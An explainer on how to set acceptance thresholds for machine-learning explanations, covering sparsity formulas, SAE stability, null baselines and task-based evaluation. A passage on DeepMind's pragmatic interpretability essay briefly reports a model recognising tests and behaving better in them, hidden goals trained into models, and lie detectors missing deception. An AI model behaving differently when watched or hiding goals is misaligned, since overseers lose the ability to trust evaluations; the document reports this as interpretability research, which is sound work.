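# Setting acceptance thresholds for explanation quality: sparsity, stability and the detail of feature descriptions

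## What an acceptance threshold for an explanation is

An acceptance threshold for an explanation is the score at which someone accepts the explanation for a stated use. The explanations here are simplified accounts of why a machine-learning model gave a certain output, or of what some part inside it computes. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can read its reasoning from them. The field that tries to produce readable explanations is called explainable AI (XAI), or interpretability when the work concerns a model's internal parts.

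Researchers have devised several hundred ways of scoring explanations, but you can't tell from a score alone whether an explanation is good enough to rely on. If the explanation of a loan refusal gets 0.7 out of 1 for accuracy, the bank still has to decide whether 0.7 is high enough, and whether 0.6 would have been.

### The things that get judged

The most studied kind of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. An input can be a word, a pixel or a column in a table. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares two methods on a model that detects attacks on a mobile network from 92 inputs. SHAP, a common attribution method, gives a positive score to between 20 and 25 inputs per decision. VoTE-XAI, a logic-based method that computes a minimal explanation, includes 6 to 15.

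Other explanations concern the inside of the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to express a model's internal activations (the numbers passing between its layers) as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, together with the activation that shows how strongly it is present, is a learned feature. For example, a learned feature might be active wherever a text mentions a river and close to zero everywhere else. A person or, more often, another language model then writes a feature description, a short text stating what makes the feature activate, such as "names of rivers".

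A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. For example, given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model usually continues with "Mary". A researcher might trace this behaviour to about two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, and claim that the rest of the model contributes little to it.

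In each case the explanation is a simplification, so it will be wrong or incomplete somewhere. The description "names of rivers" may fit nine in ten of the texts that activate the feature, and somebody has to decide whether that is good enough.

### The properties people want

Four properties come up often. Sparsity means an explanation uses few elements, such as few inputs or few learned features active at once. Stability means the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly or when someone runs the method again. Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how well the explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation seems to a person.

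Papers use different terms for stability. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a large review of ways to score explanations, divides it into "continuity" for similar inputs and "consistency" for repeated runs on the same input. Some other papers call continuity "robustness".

Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse, but an explanation can have one without the other. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the heatmap of important pixels highlights the branch. A viewer finds this odd but can't tell whether the explanation method has failed or the model really does use branches to recognise birds. In the second case, the heatmap is faithful even though it looks odd.

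None of these properties is worth much alone. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a heatmap covering the whole image leaves out nothing relevant, and that an explanation naming the same concept for every input is completely stable and very concise. Both explanations are useless, yet each can pass even a strict threshold if it covers only one property.

### Four choices between a property and a decision

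Anyone accepting or rejecting explanations has to choose a property, a measure for it, the measure's settings, and the score that counts as acceptable. Papers often make only the first three choices.

Someone who chooses to measure sparsity, for example, must still decide what to count. Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 works that score an explanation by its size. The measures in these works include file size in bytes, the number of inputs whose importance exceeds some cut-off, and concentration statistics that need no cut-off. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, call the mapping from properties to metrics "neither unique nor exact", and warn that different metrics for the same property can lead to different conclusions.

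Measurement settings are numbers fixed inside a measure. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) asked whether attribution methods explain language models equally well for text about women and text about men. One of their seven measures was sparsity, which they defined as the number of words (strictly, tokens) with an importance above 0.1. That cutoff determines which tokens are counted, not whether an explanation is good enough. They needed no pass mark because they only wanted to know whether the scores differed between the two groups.

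In an invented example, an explanation gives the five words of a sentence the importances 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06. Three words count as important if the setting is 0.1, and all five do if it is 0.05. If the acceptance threshold is no more than four important words, the same explanation passes at the first setting and fails at the second. A published threshold of four words is therefore incomplete unless the setting of 0.1 is published with it.

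SAEs have a similar difficulty. Their sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of learned features active at once. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard definition of "active", which is that a feature's absolute activation exceeds a cut-off, typically 10⁻⁵. With that cut-off, a feature with an activation of 0.00002 adds as much to the count as one with an activation of 5. The paper therefore also reports how many features, taken from the strongest down, make up 75% or 95% of the total activation on an input. This deals with the near-zero features, but the count then depends on which percentage is chosen.

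One alternative to choosing a single cut-off is to report results at several. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) computes sparsity at eleven cut-offs from 0.0 to 1.0 and plots the curve. It also measures descriptive accuracy at several points, recording the model's accuracy after removing the 5, 10, 25, 50 and 70 inputs that the explanation ranks highest. A curve gives more information than a single count, but someone still has to decide which curves are acceptable.

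How much do these settings matter in practice? Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, tested this for heatmaps over images and scans. They compared heatmaps with a marked region where the relevant object or lesion lies, and treated every score as the product of five things:

- the explanation method;
- the form of the marked region (the full area, its edge, a box around it or a single point);
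- the metric;
- whether the metric works on the continuous heatmap or on a version reduced to a yes-or-no area;
- the cut-off for that reduction.

They then ranked the pairings of method and marked region under both versions of the heatmap and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. On simple two-dimensional shapes τ was 0.67. On a set of chest CT scans it was −0.17, and the best-scoring form of region changed for three of the four methods tested. They tested only four methods, and their resampling check covers variation between images, not the choice of methods. A metric that checks only whether the single most important point lies inside the region barely changed across ten cut-offs, while one based on the distance between two shapes changed most. The scores measure agreement with a human marking, so they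 are closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and Karagoz and colleagues caution that a high score does not establish faithfulness.

Faithfulness measures also have settings. A common measure, deletion AUC, removes the highest-ranked inputs step by step and tracks how fast the model's confidence falls. In an image, each removed pixel has to be replaced with something, such as black, an average colour or a blur. Gipiškis and Kurasova note that the score is highly sensitive to this choice. An explanation can even score well only because the altered image looks so unnatural that the model loses confidence.

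An acceptance threshold needs a different justification from a measurement setting. Researchers can defend a setting on technical grounds, for example by showing that results hardly change when they vary it. An acceptance threshold, such as "no more than four words", needs a reason based on how the explanation will be used. Four words might suit a customer reading a refusal letter, while an auditor with a week available might accept forty. The literature uses "threshold" for both, which makes the distinction harder to see.

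The table sets out the four choices for each kind of explanation. The numbers in its last column are invented.

| Explanation | Property | Measure | Measurement setting | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution for a sentence | Sparsity | Number of important words | Importance above 0.1 | At most 4 words |
| SAE | Sparsity | L0 | Activation above 10⁻⁵ | At most 60 |
| Feature description | Faithfulness | Detection score: how accurately a judge, given only the description, tells texts that activate the feature from texts that do not | Which texts the judge sees | At least 85% |
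| Circuit | Faithfulness | Share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit works normally | What replaces the output of the other components | At least 90% |

The last column is usually empty. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a reporting card for every new metric. Its twelve fields include the target property, the assumptions, the known failure cases and the ways to game the score, but there is no field for an acceptable score. Some papers do set thresholds. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), which describes a system that rejects low-quality explanations, divides stability and faithfulness scores into high and low quality, and repeats its experiments with other cut-offs to check that the findings hold.

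### What the surveys found

In 2022 there was no agreed score at which an explanation counted as good enough. For *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) read fifteen surveys published between 2017 and 2021. Together these covered between 739 and 2,750 articles, depending on how much their reading lists overlapped. For each criterion, they looked for a definition, a way of using it and a threshold value for quality.

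They identified eleven groups of criteria that can be measured in some form. Four concern the model itself (performance, fairness, privacy, reliability), and five concern the explanation, including fidelity and the requirement that identical cases get identical explanations. The other two concern the user and are satisfaction with the explanation and appropriate trust, meaning how well a user tells the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. Sparsity is not on the list. They found no value that marks an acceptable level for any of the eleven, and they observed that individual researchers decide for themselves what level is sufficient.

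This finding has two limitations. Löfström and colleagues read surveys, so they could easily have missed a threshold proposed in a single study. Also, four of the five criteria for the explanation itself came from just one of the fifteen surveys, so it is unsurprising that those four have no agreed threshold. The lack of an agreed threshold is more informative for fidelity and appropriate trust, which more than half of the surveys listed as necessary.

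Löfström and colleagues also explain why the gap matters. Without a threshold, one can show that one method produces a higher level of appropriate trust than another, but not that either has reached an acceptable level. The intrusion-detection figures illustrate the same problem for sparsity. VoTE-XAI gave shorter explanations than SHAP in all three of the paper's use cases. In the second, with 478 inputs, it listed 27 to 41 of them against SHAP's 59 to 90. So it won, with explanations longer than the 20 to 25 inputs with which SHAP had lost in the first. Whether a security analyst can do anything with 41 inputs is a question about analysts, and no ranking of the two methods will answer it. (Even the ranking depends partly on a setting. The paper counts every input with a positive SHAP score, and a higher cut-off would shorten SHAP's lists.)

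By January 2026, when the VXAI review appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, there were far more measures but not many more thresholds. Dembinsky and colleagues worked from original papers rather than surveys. They reviewed 1,459, screened 866 in full, kept the 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of one, and sorted these into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups address fidelity directly. They write that "few metrics offer clear thresholds or benchmarks" for good quality, and they list practical thresholds as an open question.

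The change from "none" in 2022 to "few" may not reflect any progress, because the two reviews covered different material. The VXAI review leaves out measures that need human participants, including those of appropriate trust and satisfaction. It also excludes papers that only apply an existing metric, which is where a hospital or bank would most likely report its own pass mark for a well-known measure. The review also has little on newer kinds of explanation. It found 25 groups of metrics that apply to feature attributions, but only two with documented use for explanations in natural language, such as feature descriptions.

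In the absence of thresholds, Dembinsky and colleagues advise practitioners to compare their explanations with naïve or random ones. The score that a measure gives to random or meaningless explanations is its null baseline. The comparison takes little effort and is worth making, because there is no reason to use an attribution that does no better than shuffled scores. But a random explanation is a very weak competitor, and the objection from 2022 applies to beating it as much as to beating any other. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing the explanations that AI-enabled medical devices give, provides no acceptance threshold for any of its four criteria, but leaves room for users to set one for each.

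## Four views of where the threshold should come from

If the users of a medical device have to set the acceptance threshold themselves, they could base it on any of four things researchers have proposed: scores that everyone reports in the same way, the opinions or performance of the people who read the explanations, how far the scores are from those of random explanations, or the effect on a particular task. Few researchers rely on only one of these, but they disagree about which should determine the threshold.

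### Common measures

Auditors have no agreed way to grade the explanations a company gives for its model's decisions, which is one argument for common measures. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that any explanation is therefore acceptable today. The EU's AI Act requires transparency from high-risk systems, and they fear that explanation will become a formality if nobody can test its quality.

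Seth and Sankarapu also worry about manipulation, because a researcher who can choose a measure's settings can keep adjusting them until the favoured method wins. They want a core set of benchmarks for properties such as fidelity and robustness, built so that no choice of settings can change the result, with further measures for individual sectors such as healthcare and finance.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) make a narrower proposal in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different features if their random starting points differ. They propose a score for how well the features of separate runs match, and want researchers to report it routinely, alongside sparsity and reconstruction (how closely the SAE's output matches the original activations). They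 don't set a passing score, and a team with a single applied project may skip the measurement if it lists the omission as a limitation.

One reason to ask for scores before setting a pass mark is that nobody can tell whether a score is unusually low until many people have published theirs. After that, a team with a poor score would be expected to explain it, and a regulator would have figures on which to base a rule. Some critics say that interpretability can be good enough without perfect consistency. Song and colleagues reply that somebody must then define "good enough" in numbers and check it, though they don't do so themselves.

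On this view, a good threshold is one that a recognised body has published together with the measure and its settings, and that everyone in a sector has to meet. But a norm based on practice reflects what current methods achieve, so if they are all poor, an average score is still poor. A published score also becomes a target, and Seth and Sankarapu themselves warn of explanations that score well on a metric but misdescribe the model. Their demand that settings make no difference is ambitious, since Karagoz and colleagues found that rankings changed when they reduced heatmaps to yes-or-no areas.

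Song and colleagues point out another risk in their own proposal. Features for low-resource languages or minority groups may recur less reliably because the relevant text is rare, so a uniform threshold could remove the features needed to investigate bias.

### The people who read the explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". If that is the goal, a score that involves no people can't show that an explanation has reached it.

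Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, give the example of an underground map that shows stops and transfer points but ignores distance and direction. Passengers can still use it to get where they want to go. They call such explanations "true enough". A strict accuracy score would penalise the map for errors that don't matter to passengers.

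One way to let readers decide is to ask whether they find the explanation satisfying or trustworthy. The other is to test what they can do with it, such as predicting the model's output or spotting its mistakes. Sokol and Vogt note that the two methods can give contradictory results.

Opinion is the weaker basis for a threshold, because an explanation with the form of a reason but no content could still satisfy people. Sokol and Vogt cite a 1978 study in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the request was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason.

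A threshold based on how well people perform a task using the explanation is harder to game. For example, an explanation might pass if nine in ten loan officers can say which change to an application would reverse the decision. But that figure applies only to those officers and the time they had. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise expect a doctor at the bedside to have less time for an explanation than a scientist. They also expect some specialists to prefer a larger explanation that confirms what they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

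Readers can also misinterpret a correct explanation. According to Sokol and Vogt, diagrams of decision trees have misled people into picking the input at the top as the most important. And a loan officer can perform well with an explanation that is wrong about the model, provided the error doesn't affect the test cases. This is the hardest problem for anyone who wants readers to set the threshold, because readers can't see what the model computes.

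### Distance from random explanations

In a well-known neuroscience demonstration, researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions, because they had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks, where an interpretability method can produce a plausible explanation even if the network's weights are random. Before deciding whether a score of 0.7 is high enough, one should therefore find out what a random network would have scored.

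The paper frames this as a hypothesis test. A researcher chooses a statistic T for how well an explanation fits and computes it for the real network. She then makes B randomised versions of the network, runs the same interpretability method on each, and computes T again every time. If K of the randomised versions score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

p = (K + 1) / (B + 1)

Suppose she makes 99 randomised versions and two of them match or beat the real network. Then p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03, and the explanation passes if she set the limit at 0.05 beforehand. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction keeps the rate of false alarms at or below that limit. It also means she needs at least 19 versions for any explanation to reach 0.05.

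*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the same idea to the stability of SAEs. It reports each stability score beside the score that random dictionaries get on the same measure. With a small computing budget, SAEs could seem fully trained, judging by their reconstruction score, while their features matched across runs hardly better than random directions.

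With this approach, the researcher still has to choose a null baseline by deciding what to randomise. That choice partly determines how demanding the threshold is, even if the threshold doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists options including reinitialising all the weights, reinitialising one block, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained version of the same model. A partly trained model has already learned a good deal, so it should usually be harder to beat than random weights.

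Random explanations are also weak competitors, so an explanation can pass even a strict test against them and still be worthless. For example, if every random network scores between 0.50 and 0.51, an explanation that scores 0.53 passes easily. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting the calibrated scores together with checks against a known answer or a practical task, because no single measure is sufficient.

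### Usefulness for a task

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, some systems, such as machines that sort post by postal code, need no explanation. People can do without one where errors have no serious consequences, or where long experience has shown that the system works. Elsewhere, people need explanations because they can't fully specify what they want. For example, nobody can list every way a complex system might fail, or write a complete definition of fairness. These gaps differ between applications, so the explanations needed to fill them differ too. On this view there is no general pass mark, and an explanation is adequate if it improves results on the task at hand.

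Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels at which researchers can evaluate explanations:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. It should include a comparison with how much explanations written by humans help.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people, often without special training, and a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output.
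- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. A formal property such as sparsity stands in for quality.

Most of the measures described so far are functionally grounded. They take few resources, and Doshi-Velez and Kim accept them when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Otherwise they depend on earlier studies with people. Calling a method better because it is sparser assumes that such studies have already shown sparser explanations to be better. A threshold such as "at most four words" needs the same evidence. Researchers also can't simply apply it to another kind of explanation, because one prototype (a typical example shown to the reader) can contain far more information than one input.

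Ideally, researchers would know how well each method works for each task. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a huge table of these results. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. They acknowledge that filling the table would be expensive. Four years later, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, found that researchers in that field rarely used application-grounded evaluation because it takes a long time and is specific to one application.

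Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes a more recent argument for judging by use. It explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team changed direction. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, comparing them by their reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, and now believes that this slowed its progress. An error of zero would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and the researchers couldn't work out what any other value implied or what error they needed.

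They learned more from trying SAEs on tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. However, SAEs helped researchers discover things they weren't looking for. An SAE can evidently be good enough for one purpose and not for another, and a single cut-off on reconstruction error would not show this.

The team therefore recommends "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) connects these tasks to concrete safety goals. In one such task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. The team also tells researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.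 Researchers then have to judge an explanation against a simple alternative that works rather than a random one.

On this view, full understanding isn't necessary. The essay's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognising tests and behaved better in them. Anthropic's researchers partly corrected for this by subtracting a single direction from the model's activations, although their understanding of what was happening inside it was very incomplete.

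Judging an explanation by its use still requires a threshold, because someone has to decide how far it must reduce a doctor's error rate. Hospitals have experience deciding which error rates they can tolerate, but nobody has comparable experience with reconstruction error, so a threshold based on the task is easier to set.

The choice of task is a bigger problem. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception. Some uses also can't be foreseen. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He argues that when competing hypotheses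 are hard to tell apart, understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. For Gao, an explanation that only helps with today's tasks may fall well short of that goal.

### Why the parts need their own tests

Sokol and Vogt wrote before the DeepMind essay and were responding to tests of whole explanation systems on users, but their objection applies to any test that measures only the final result.

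An explanation system has several parts. LIME, a popular attribution method, turns the input into units that people can read, generates altered versions of it, and produces the explanation from the model's responses. Each step has its own settings, and someone must then present the result as a chart or text. An overall test of how well doctors do with the system doesn't show which part is at fault when they do badly, and the underlying numbers may still be wrong when they do well.

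Sokol and Vogt consider an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, because people will act on it, and a correct but ineffective one merely wasted effort. They recommend following software engineers, who test each component separately, then in groups, then as a complete system, and finally with users. Algorithmic checks would establish whether the numbers match the model, and user studies would test how people respond to them. This could also save work, because a new method for producing a familiar type of explanation would need only the algorithmic checks if earlier user studies had tested that type.

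Their proposal implies at least two thresholds, one for correctness and one for effectiveness, and a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. They give no value for either threshold. Their underground map example also suggests that the correctness threshold depends on use, since a map accurate enough for a passenger wouldn't help an engineer plan a tunnel.

The DeepMind researchers run into the same problem when they discuss stopping a model from behaving differently in tests. They say a core difficulty is checking that a change in behaviour isn't just a side effect of the intervention. Success on the task doesn't settle that. The two positions are compatible, because the task determines how correct an explanation has to be, and a separate check is needed to find out whether it is that correct.

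### What remains in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether a correct threshold exists. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract, so how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. If they are right, faithfulness has a proper scale, but that doesn't provide a cut-off, just as being able to measure height doesn't tell a builder how high to make a door. Others doubt that such a scale exists. Song and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' findings that several incompatible explanations can account for the same behaviour, which raises the question of what a faithful explanation should be faithful to.

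The dispute over instability follows from this. If a model has one true set of features, two training runs that find different sets can't both have found it, but if features are just a convenient way of dividing up the model's activations, there is no reason to expect the runs to agree. Song and colleagues answer that even a convenient division is more useful when it is stable, because researchers build circuits and interventions on it. They accept that a single run is enough for early exploration, but object to treating its results as established science or as evidence that a model is safe.

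How exact a feature description must be depends on what it is used for. "Names of rivers" is probably enough for someone skimming thousands of features for anything suspicious. Someone who plans to switch the feature off needs to know whether it also responds to lakes, or responds only to rivers in Europe. A longer description can be more exact but harder to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest counting the units in which the reader thinks, so that "neurological disorder" might be one unit for a doctor even though it covers many diseases. The right amount of detail would then vary with the reader as well as the task.

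Researchers also disagree about how much of a model's behaviour a circuit must reproduce. Gao wants circuits that are rigorously faithful, while the DeepMind team accepts partial understanding if it leads to a useful intervention. Someone who starts from null baselines would first ask how much of the behaviour an equally large random set of components reproduces.

The last question is who should choose the threshold. Seth and Sankarapu want researchers, industry and regulators to set standards together. The DeepMind team leaves the choice of proxy task to the researchers doing the work, and asks them to consider whether success would really change their minds. That may be reasonable in a laboratory, where a bad choice mostly wastes the team's own time. Letting a bank choose is much less reasonable, because it benefits from a low threshold for explaining its refusals, and the applicants who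 would need a high one to contest a refusal usually have no say.

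## Whether there is a right amount of sparsity

Sparsity is the easiest property to write a limit for. A rule such as "no more than four inputs" requires no statistics or test subjects, and a refused loan applicant can check it by counting. But the choice of four needs a justification. The limit could be based on how much a person can take in, or on how much accuracy an explanation loses as it gets shorter. For SAEs, it could also be based on how many concepts the model represents at a time, if that number is fixed.

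### Four formulas

Suppose an attribution method scores n inputs, and someone drops the minus signs and scales the scores to add up to 1. Call the results a₁ to aₙ. Four formulas for their sparsity are common:

- **Count above a cut-off.** The number of inputs with aᵢ > t. Dhaini and colleagues used this one.
- **Share above a cut-off.** The same count divided by n.
- **Entropy.** H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ. It is 0 when one input has all the importance, and ln n when every input has the same amount.
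- **Gini index.** With the scores sorted from smallest to largest, G = Σ (2i − n − 1) aᵢ / n. It is 0 when every input has the same importance and close to 1 when a single input out of many has all of it.

Entropy and the Gini index measure sparsity without a cut-off. For this reason, *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) uses entropy in its benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, whose input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The older measure, the share of features that an explanation method selects, doesn't directly apply to a method that gives every feature some weight.

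The four formulas can differ on which of two explanations is shorter. In an invented example, explanation A gives six inputs the scores 0.70, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06. Explanation B gives them 0.34, 0.33, 0.33, 0, 0 and 0.

| Measure | A | B | Shorter explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, t = 0.05 | 6 | 3 | B |
| Count, t = 0.10 | 1 | 3 | A |
| Share, t = 0.05 | 100% | 50% | B |
| Share, t = 0.10 | 17% | 50% | A |
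| Entropy (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms) | 1.094 | 1.099 | A, barely |
| Gini index | 0.533 | 0.503 | A, slightly |

Moving the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.10 reverses the order. The two explanations have almost the same entropy. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally important inputs that would have the same entropy, which is 2.99 for A and 3.00 for B. Yet few readers would call them equally long, because A has one dominant reason and some minor ones, while B has three reasons of about the same weight. Someone who only wants the main reason would probably prefer A, but someone who has to verify every input on the list would prefer B.

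An explanation can also pass a limit on the count without singling out any words. If it spreads its importance evenly over 50 words, each word gets 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.1, the count is zero, which is within any upper limit. Its entropy of 3.91 would reveal the even spread. A team that uses a count should therefore set a minimum as well as a maximum, or check the entropy too.

The Gini index has a different problem, because it depends on how many inputs the model has. If the example above had six more inputs that the model ignored, the index would rise from 0.533 to 0.767 for A and from 0.503 to 0.752 for B, while the count and the entropy would stay the same. So a Gini limit that suits an intrusion detector with 92 inputs would be much easier to meet on one with 478.

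Some methods produce weights between 0 and 1, and others make a yes-or-no selection. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that any weight other than 0 or 1 can add new meaning or noise to the graph passed to the network. A yes-or-no selection avoids this, but someone usually has to choose the cutoff.

Even the direction of the score varies. When sparsity is measured by entropy, a higher score means a longer or more even explanation. Dhaini and colleagues report both a count, which is higher for longer explanations, and a Gini index, which is higher for more concentrated ones. In work on SAEs, "high sparsity" usually means few active features, but the same authors may list "sparsities" of 20 and 640, where 640 is less sparse. A requirement of "sparsity of at least 0.8" could therefore mean that explanations must be very short or very long, depending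 on which paper the formula came from.

### What a short explanation leaves out

A threshold on faithfulness alone will favour long explanations since, as Rathee and colleagues point out, the whole input is a perfectly faithful one. (The same is true of circuits, since the complete network reproduces all of its own behaviour.)

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) study self-explaining graph networks. Such a network gives each edge of a graph a weight between 0 and 1 and then predicts the graph's class from the weighted graph, so the weights serve as the explanation. The researchers define fidelity error as the share of graphs for which the explanation and the whole graph lead to different predicted classes. Their "sparsity" is the average edge weight, so a higher figure means a longer explanation.

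The table below shows how three of the network designs they tested scored on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules. The last column measures how well the weights separate the edges that humans annotated as important from the rest, where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance.

| Network | Fidelity error | Average edge weight | Agreement with annotated edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.37% | 88.7% | 91.7% |
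| GSAT | 1.11% | 44.4% | 99.0% |
| SMGNN | 1.72% | 20.3% | 98.1% |

A limit of 1% on the fidelity error would accept GAT and reject the other two. But GAT's error is low because it keeps almost everything, and its weights agree least with the annotation. Tai and colleagues warn that redundant explanations can get better fidelity scores. The comparison is a little rough, because each row is a separate network with its own built-in explanations. The fidelity errors also varied between the ten trained copies of each design, with a standard deviation of 0.53 points for GAT and 1.09 for SMGNN. The differences in length are much larger than that.

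Can an explanation also be too short? SMGNN is trained to keep its explanations small by adding a penalty to its training objective:

prediction error + β × average edge weight

A larger β favors brevity more strongly. On a set of artificial graphs, accuracy stayed around 95% to 97% at smaller values of β, then fell to about 93% at β = 0.5 and to 81% at β = 1. At β = 1, the weights of the important edges had also come to depend heavily on the weights around them, which suggests that the pressure for brevity was too strong for the network to mark those edges reliably.

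Shortening an explanation therefore does visible damage beyond a certain point. Below that point, accuracy hardly changes with β, so it is no basis for preferring one length over another. In earlier work that Tai and colleagues cite, choosing the strength of the sparsity pressure by accuracy on held-out data tended to make it too weak, leaving redundant edges in the explanation.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) make the choice explicit by letting the user set a budget of k inputs. In the simplest version of their problem, an explanation is a set S of at most k inputs. Its relevance error is the chance that the model would decide differently on another case z that matches the original case x on everything in S:

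P( f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z and x agree on S )

One of their examples is a loan approval. Guaranteeing that the model approves a loan might require six conditions, including income, debts, citizenship and years of employment. With k = 2, the explanation keeps only income and the debt-to-income ratio. If its relevance error is 0.02, the model would still refuse 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions.

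One can fix k and look for the set with the smallest error, or fix the error and look for the smallest set. Either way, the fixed number has to come from outside the method. The advantage is that the user can see how changing it affects the other number. An applicant could reasonably accept a 2% error in exchange for four fewer conditions, but a regulator checking the same model might not.

In their experiments, Koriche and colleagues use a richer kind of explanation, which gives each selected input a weight showing whether it raised or lowered the result. They tested it on neural networks trained on 16 datasets. Limiting explanations to five inputs reduced fidelity by amounts that varied widely between datasets. The table gives the fidelity error (a squared-error score where 0 is perfect) for the best five-input explanation and for one that can use any number of inputs but has a limit on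 their total weight.

| Dataset | Inputs after encoding | Error with five inputs | Error without the limit of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Charges | 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.224 | 0.124 |

Five inputs are plenty for the first model, but a limit of five slightly lowers the second model's accuracy and nearly doubles the error for Nomao. The same fixed limit would therefore not suit all three.

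Koriche and colleagues also varied the budget, up to eight inputs. At every budget, their methods had a lower relevance error than LIME, the attribution method described earlier. That is good evidence about which method to use, but not about what k should be.

Their theory does contain one argument for a small k. Computing the relevance error exactly is extremely hard for a neural network, so they minimise the fidelity error and prove a bound:

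relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

Here σ controls how closely the comparison cases resemble the original. At σ = 1, about a quarter of the inputs change, and the multiplier is 1.87 for two inputs, 4.79 for five and 12.3 for eight. Each extra input must cut the fidelity error by more than a quarter, or the guarantee weakens. But this is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual relevance error may well keep falling as k grows. With a larger σ, the multiplier approaches 1 and the argument largely stops applying.

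### How much a person can take in

Koriche and colleagues justify small budgets with psychology. They cite George Miller's 1956 finding that people can hold about seven separate items in short-term memory, and later work that puts the limit at four or five when the items interact. Their main experiments use k = 5.

These limits transfer only loosely to explanations. Someone reading a refusal letter has the reasons on paper and doesn't need to memorise them. The difficulty also depends on whether the reasons interact. Ten may be manageable if each adds to or subtracts from a score, because a reader can take them one at a time, but three may already be hard if one matters only in combination with the other two. The number of inputs is therefore a crude measure of how hard an explanation is to follow.

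Many papers nevertheless treat length as a measure of understanding. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) describe sparsity as measuring how easily a user understands an explanation, although their study had no human participants. They call studies with people a "critical complement" to their own figures, and they cite a finding that casts some doubt on the assumption. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes, possibly because of information overload.

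If overload is the cause, shorter explanations might help, which would support a limit on length. But the finding also shows why ease of reading is the wrong thing to optimise. An explanation is supposed to help a loan officer catch a bad decision, and a model can seem easy to follow without doing that. To base a limit on how people perform, researchers would therefore need to give participants explanations of different lengths and count the mistakes they catch. The best length would probably depend on the type of mistake, because a short list would show a mistake in the most important input but hide one caused by the combined effect of many small inputs.

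Koriche and colleagues cite experiments by Lage and colleagues and by Narayanan and colleagues in support of concise explanations. Evidence for conciseness does not establish a particular number, though the two claims are easy to confuse. Some institutions have picked a number anyway. For example, the guidance in US credit rules suggests giving no more than four reasons for a refusal.

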